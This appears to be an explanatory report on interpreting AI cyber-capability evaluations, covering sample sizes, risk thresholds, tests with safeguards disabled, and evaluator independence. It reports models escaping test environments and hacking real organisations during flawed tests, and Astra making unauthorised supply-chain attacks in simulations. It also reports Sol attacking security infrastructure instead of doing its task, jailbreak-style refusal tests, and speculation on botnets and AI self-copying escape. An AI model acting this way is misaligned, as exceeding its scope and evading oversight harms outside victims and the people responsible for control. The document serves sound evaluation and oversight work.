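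The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are therefore one example of how a specialist firm's mistake can affect several developers that rely on it, not three independent failures. METR (2026), which runs its own tests, reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### What evaluators changed

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, and added a program that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out what it now asks of outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

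- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a rule even if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
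- Monitor every run live, and stop it if the model goes out of scope.

AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, checking that tasks are solvable as intended, and auditing past evaluations. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems.

Blocking network access can make a test less realistic, because human attackers download tools and read documentation. CAISI adopted a compromise in 2025 to prevent cheating. It runs coding tests offline but lets models in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved websites.

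In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice that covers many of the same topics. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for advanced AI. The document groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It advises developers to give agents only the access they need, use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. It also advises them to preserve the evidence after an incident, check the containment before restarting, notify the people affected and the government, and share information publicly.

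The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. The word "implicit" matters for Anthropic's cases because the models were prompted to break into something without being told which systems were off limits. The guidance also covers near-misses, which would include some setup errors that no agent has yet exploited.

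CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies warned against relying solely on AI to monitor AI and called for outside auditors. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much to read. Reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,500 person-years, and reading just the 9.2 million that the first scan selected would take about 85. People can realistically test the monitors, examine the worst alerts and read a random sample of the rest.

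### Records to look for in a report

A reader can't repeat the review, but a report can give enough detail to show how much the result depends on it.

| Record | What the report should give | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | The number of runs left out, and the rule for leaving them out | Evaluators may have dropped runs that went badly |
| Failed runs | The number that ended in a refusal, a fault, an exhausted budget or an honest failure | A refusal may look like inability |
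| Interventions | Every hint, restart and approval, and anything left over from earlier runs | The model may not have acted alone |
| Rescored results | Scores before and after review, and who reviewed them | Spurious successes may have inflated the score |

Suppose a model attempts the library task 100 times. It solves the task as intended in 50 runs, finds a leaked flag in 20, fails in 20 and encounters a broken server in 10. The scoring program reports 70%. If reviewers count the runs with leaked flags as failures, the score is 50%. If they also exclude the runs with a broken server, it is 56%. If they exclude both kinds of run, it is 71%. All four figures correctly describe the same runs, so readers need the counts and the scoring rule as well as the percentage.

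GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed on Zero Energy, and a twelfth run was interrupted. Knowing about the interrupted run makes the result easier for readers to interpret. If Astra had failed that run, its success rate would have been 92%.

NIST recommends that evaluators also share transcripts, or at least their settings and review methods. Public transcripts from SWE-bench let outsiders reassess old results after someone discovered a loophole. Cyber evaluators often have good reasons to keep transcripts private, since these may contain working exploits or the answers to tests still in use. A report should also disclose who had to approve it. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information.

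## What a result can support

A genuine success supports some claims much more strongly than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy show that it can break into that network from the position it was given. They are much weaker evidence about how many real companies it could break into, and almost no evidence about whether more companies will be attacked.

### Claims and the evidence they need

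| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a real flaw | Someone reproduces the flaw, and a person who knows the project confirms that it affects security | How often the model's other reports are right |
| Most of its reports are right | Reviewers check a random sample against a stated standard | Whether attackers could use the flaws |
| It can exploit a given flaw | A working exploit for that flaw, on a target with its normal protections | Whether the model could have found the flaw unaided |
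| It completes an undefended simulated attack | One genuine run from start to finish, without human help | Whether defenders would have stopped it |
| It is better than another model | Both models attempt the same tasks under the same limits, often enough to rule out luck | Whether either is dangerous |
| It can break into well-defended companies | Successes on several different networks whose defenders respond to alarms | How many attackers could get the model to do this |
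| It helps a person of given skill | A randomised trial with people of that skill | Whether such people would attack anyone |
| It cannot do something | Many failures on solvable tasks, with good tools, large budgets and no refusals | Whether a better harness would change the result |
| It raises real-world harm | More successful attacks or larger losses than there would have been without the model | How much harm the next model will do |

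Evidence for one row doesn't necessarily support the next. A model could fail every simulated attack and still help novices, and one that attacks networks very well might add little to real-world harm if few criminals can get access to it. The last row is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One verified success proves that an ability exists, at least under the conditions of the test, while a failure shows only that the ability did not appear in that setup.

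In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system, but The Decoder reports that a newer version later succeeded. The newer version may have had an ability that the older one lacked, so its success doesn't show that the first result was wrong. But anyone who had concluded from the April failure that AI couldn't carry out such attacks would soon have been proved wrong.

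A model can fail a task many times in a row and still have a dangerous success rate. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and one that succeeds 45% of the time has about the same chance of failing five in a row. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300 straight failures, and the result applies only to that task and harness.

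OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what GPT-6 Astra can do. This holds for verified successes but not for every score, because OpenAI says in the same document that memorisation may have inflated Astra's result on ExploitBench. A score can understate what the model could do with more help and still overstate what it worked out for itself.

Developers sometimes need to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. AISI has published a template for making this "inability" argument about cyber capabilities in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Failures on easy tasks are more persuasive evidence than failures on hard ones. A model that fails at every stage of an attack, even when the earlier stages have been completed for it, is unlikely to manage the whole attack. But if a model completes every stage separately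 and fails only at joining them, it might just need a better harness.

### How much ten runs can show

Suppose one model completes a range in 2 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. The uncertainty in these rates is far larger than the difference between them, so we can't conclude that the second model is better.

| Result | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
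| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These are exact binomial intervals, which assume that the runs are independent. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least twice, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most twice.

Two models that each succeed 25% of the time would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 20% from one of 30%, an evaluator would need about 290 runs per model. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, that would cost about $49,000 per model.

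Larger gaps can also be due to chance. A news story, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, reports that the earlier version solved "just 3 of 10". If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the two scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence by themselves.

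Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of runs by also comparing how many steps each model completed. They can also use more of their runs on tests where the results are still uncertain. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, does this by repeating a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

A perfect score from a small sample also leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model with true success rate *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*¹², which equals 5% when *p* is about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 therefore gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 gives one of 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster, but the success rates don't show which model is more reliable.

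The 78% applies only to runs on Zero Energy with the same head start, tools and disabled safeguards. Repeating the test 100 times would make the estimate more precise, but only for that network. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all the world's company networks, solving one network out of one would give a lower bound of only 5% for the share that the model could solve. To generalise to other companies, evaluators need to test more networks.

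The meaning of a percentage also depends on whether it counts attempts or tasks. On Irregular's simulated campaigns, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, but in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on six, and in 27% of attempts on average. The number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the average success rate is more relevant to one who will lose access after the first mistake.

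### From scores to risk thresholds

AI developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of risk at which they have said they will take further precautions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training the model. It is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk.
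- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. This is the most common kind for cyber risk.
- An outcome threshold describes a harmful scenario, such as the takeover of a company's network, and asks how much the model contributes to it. Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.
- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability or severity of harm. It measures what people care about most directly, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

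Most companies' cyber thresholds concern AI that either helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks without a person. The Forum acknowledges that the wording leaves a lot to judgement. Several companies refer to "significant" or "material" uplift without saying how much that is, and there is little agreement on what makes a target well protected.

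The same result can therefore carry different weight under different companies' thresholds. Amazon's threshold is about uplift to a moderately skilled person, so Zero Energy, which involved no human attackers, provides little evidence about it. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best practices, such as installing all security updates. Zero Energy lacked recent updates and gave the models a head start, so the result arguably falls short of that threshold. AISI nevertheless thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

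OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can produce zero-day exploits against many hardened systems unaided, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI began treating models as High in February 2026.

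On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say which of the two criteria Astra might meet. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

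"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "can". Failures are such weak evidence of inability that a developer that took the phrase literally could hardly ever rule out anything for a capable model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, even though Sol might have done better with more help. Experts have to decide which doubts are serious enough to act on.

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and believed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Its main published evidence on well-protected targets was two long attacks, one on a browser and one on an operating system. In the operating system attack, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the computer. Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal test, compared with one for Sol. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

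The first criterion refers to "many" hardened systems, but the evidence covers only two, a browser and an operating system. To generalize from these, OpenAI's experts had to judge that they were representative or harder than most. That judgment may well be right, since both products are widely used and Astra found several new flaws in each. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't named either product.

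OpenAI's biology tests leave less room for this kind of judgement, because the company compares each score with a threshold, sometimes one based on how well experts did. It publishes no such thresholds for its cyber tests. A threshold would make the decision more predictable, but a poorly chosen one could be worse than none. Astra's score of 100% on flaws it may have read about suggests this risk. The Forum recommends basing the decision on several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

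Jackson and colleagues argue that companies' thresholds often rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to empirical evidence. The thresholds are often vaguely worded too, though the AI company Magic's policy includes a specific one, a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to discover new zero-days. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that lead to harm, with a probability for each factor given the ones that influence it.

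As a simplified example, suppose 2% of attempted break-ins at libraries succeed without AI, and 20% of attackers get a model's help. Suppose also that 40% of libraries have a security team and nobody is watching the rest. With the model's help, 5% of attempts succeed against libraries with a team and 30% against those without one. The success rate with help is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, and the rate across all attackers is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. If better safeguards cut the share of attackers who get help to 5%, the overall rate falls to 2.9%. If anyone can download the model and every attacker uses it, the overall rate is 20%.

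A test like Zero Energy is evidence about only one of these numbers, the 30%. Most of the others would be guesses, so the final figure could look much more precise than it is. But a critic can see each guess and recalculate the result with a different one, which is impossible when experts announce only that a model is Critical.

### Tests with the safeguards off

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of all three models it tested on Zero Energy. Thesis9 correctly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version of a model can use it to break into a real company.

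The difference can be large. OpenAI reports that, on a set of tasks useful to defenders, the default version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected organisations more access for defensive work, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks testing an organisation's own defences, the completion rates were 7.4% by default and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue.

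But the 2.4% comes from OpenAI's test of whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, not how well they resisted people trying to get around them. In a separate test with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. None of these percentages measures how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because attackers can try again after a refusal, while OpenAI can also block answers with monitoring programs and ban accounts.

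Tests without safeguards are still useful because they show what is at stake if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model, and which abilities approved users and the developer's staff have access to. They also reveal abilities that refusals could otherwise hide, so their results are a better guide to which safeguards the model needs.

Results obtained with the safeguards off also give an early indication of the capabilities anyone may soon be able to download. According to The Decoder, developers can't rely on monitoring or user limits once a model is open, because these work only while the developer controls who uses it. In one test, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when asked again. AISI found in mid-2026 that the latest open models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a closed model's results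 with the safeguards off describe what people could do with an open model within a year.

### Checking results from outside

The most impressive results are often the hardest for outsiders to check. If an evaluator published a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, other researchers could verify it, but criminals could also use it. Irregular therefore describes Astra's zero-days only in general terms, and OpenAI leaves out product names, configurations and how the exploits worked.

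Anthropic's ledger of vulnerabilities uses *hash commitments* so that people can later check that a finding's details haven't changed. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash. Anthropic first publishes the hash of each finding's details. It adds the finding's status and severity ratings after sending the report to the maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then calculate the hash of the published details and compare it with the one in the ledger.

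If the published details match the earlier hash, Anthropic must have had them when the hash first appeared and can't have rewritten them since. But the match doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious, because a mistaken report would also match its hash. The date next to each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online, so a sceptic would need a saved copy of the ledger to prove the timing. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, which prevents Anthropic from quietly deleting its mistakes, but outsiders can't tell whether it left any findings out.

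Outside experts can see more, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. AISI has public funding, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and only a developer can provide an unreleased model or turn off a closed model's safeguards. Anthropic engaged the six firms that judge its findings. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment of Astra, and the published version includes praise for OpenAI's commitment to testing and security. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or pay has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody asks for a change.

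Dependence doesn't make a result wrong, and some of these evaluators have published unwelcome findings. Irregular reported that Astra never beat a fully hardened target, which complicates OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test in which models could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software they rely on. Both results could be correct, since they come from different tests, but anyone who read only OpenAI's account would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

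Readers can better judge a report's independence if it states who paid for the work, who chose the tests, and who could change or block the text. Software maintainers are often the best check on claimed vulnerabilities, because they can reject them without the AI developer's approval. For example, curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of Anthropic's November batch as vulnerabilities.

### The case for acting early

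The best argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that fuller evidence arrives too slowly. AISI needed about five months to build Zero Energy, and open models catch up in four to seven months. A government that waited for trials with active defenders, several networks and a range of human attackers might get the results only after the models in question were free to download. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

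Many precautions are also cheap compared with the damage they could prevent. If the library could lose $100,000 in an attack, spending $2,000 on backups and updates is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that loss by more than two percentage points. The library doesn't need to know whether a model's success rate is 30% or 78% to make this decision. The spending would probably be worthwhile even if all attackers were human.

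The same reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. With a hypothetical loss of $10 trillion, even a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would justify spending $10 million. Costly measures therefore need better evidence, and ones that are easy to reverse need less. OpenAI's response in August fits this fairly well. It paused the work that didn't meet its new requirements, gathered more evidence for about three weeks, and then released the model with stronger safeguards. A permanent ban would have needed a much stronger argument than "cannot rule out".

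### The case that claims outrun the evidence

Headlines tend to leave out the conditions needed to interpret a result. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest of 12 runs, but the typical run took about 15 hours. The headline also doesn't mention that nobody was defending the network. AISI's own conclusions are much more careful. Its April report on Mythos Preview, for example, left open whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

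Some warnings go far beyond any published test. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He raised the possibility that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement.

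Martin is right that success on a simulated network doesn't establish any of these later steps. If a forecast requires five things to happen and evaluators have tested only the first, the forecast is still little more than a guess. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, makes a similar point about the claim that an advanced model could escape by copying itself to thousands of ordinary computers. He says the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist only in data centres.

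These objections are weaker against more modest claims. A criminal who pays for access to a model doesn't need it to copy itself, and a company can suffer serious losses without anyone taking over the internet. Models had also broken into several real organisations by then, during tests that went wrong. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who rejects the predictions of an AI apocalypse, told Johnson that those incidents are worth taking seriously. Amodei could answer Martin by listing each step the botnet would need. Evaluators could then test the steps that are safe to test, and outside experts could judge the rest.
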